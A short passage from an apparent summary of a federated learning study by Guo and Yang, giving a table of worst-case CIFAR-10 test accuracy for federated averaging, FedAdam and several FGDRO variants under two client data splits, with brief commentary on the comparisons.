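A smaller experiment used 100 clients and a two-layer network. Guo and Yang removed 80% of the images from five classes of CIFAR-10 and divided the reduced dataset among the clients in two ways. The table gives worst-case test accuracy in per cent.

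| Method | Very different class mixes | Similar class mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 31.4 | 36.2 |
| FedAdam | 48.6 | 44.6 |
| FGDRO-CVaR | 41.0 | 40.1 |
| FGDRO-KL | 35.6 | 41.1 |
| FGDRO-KL-Adam | 52.8 | 51.1 |

CVaR was more than five points ahead of KL when the clients had very different data, and one point behind when their data were similar. Both improved on federated averaging, but FedAdam, which doesn't reweight clients, did better than either. KL with Adam was 4.2 and 6.5 points ahead of FedAdam, but the table again has no row for local Adam alone.
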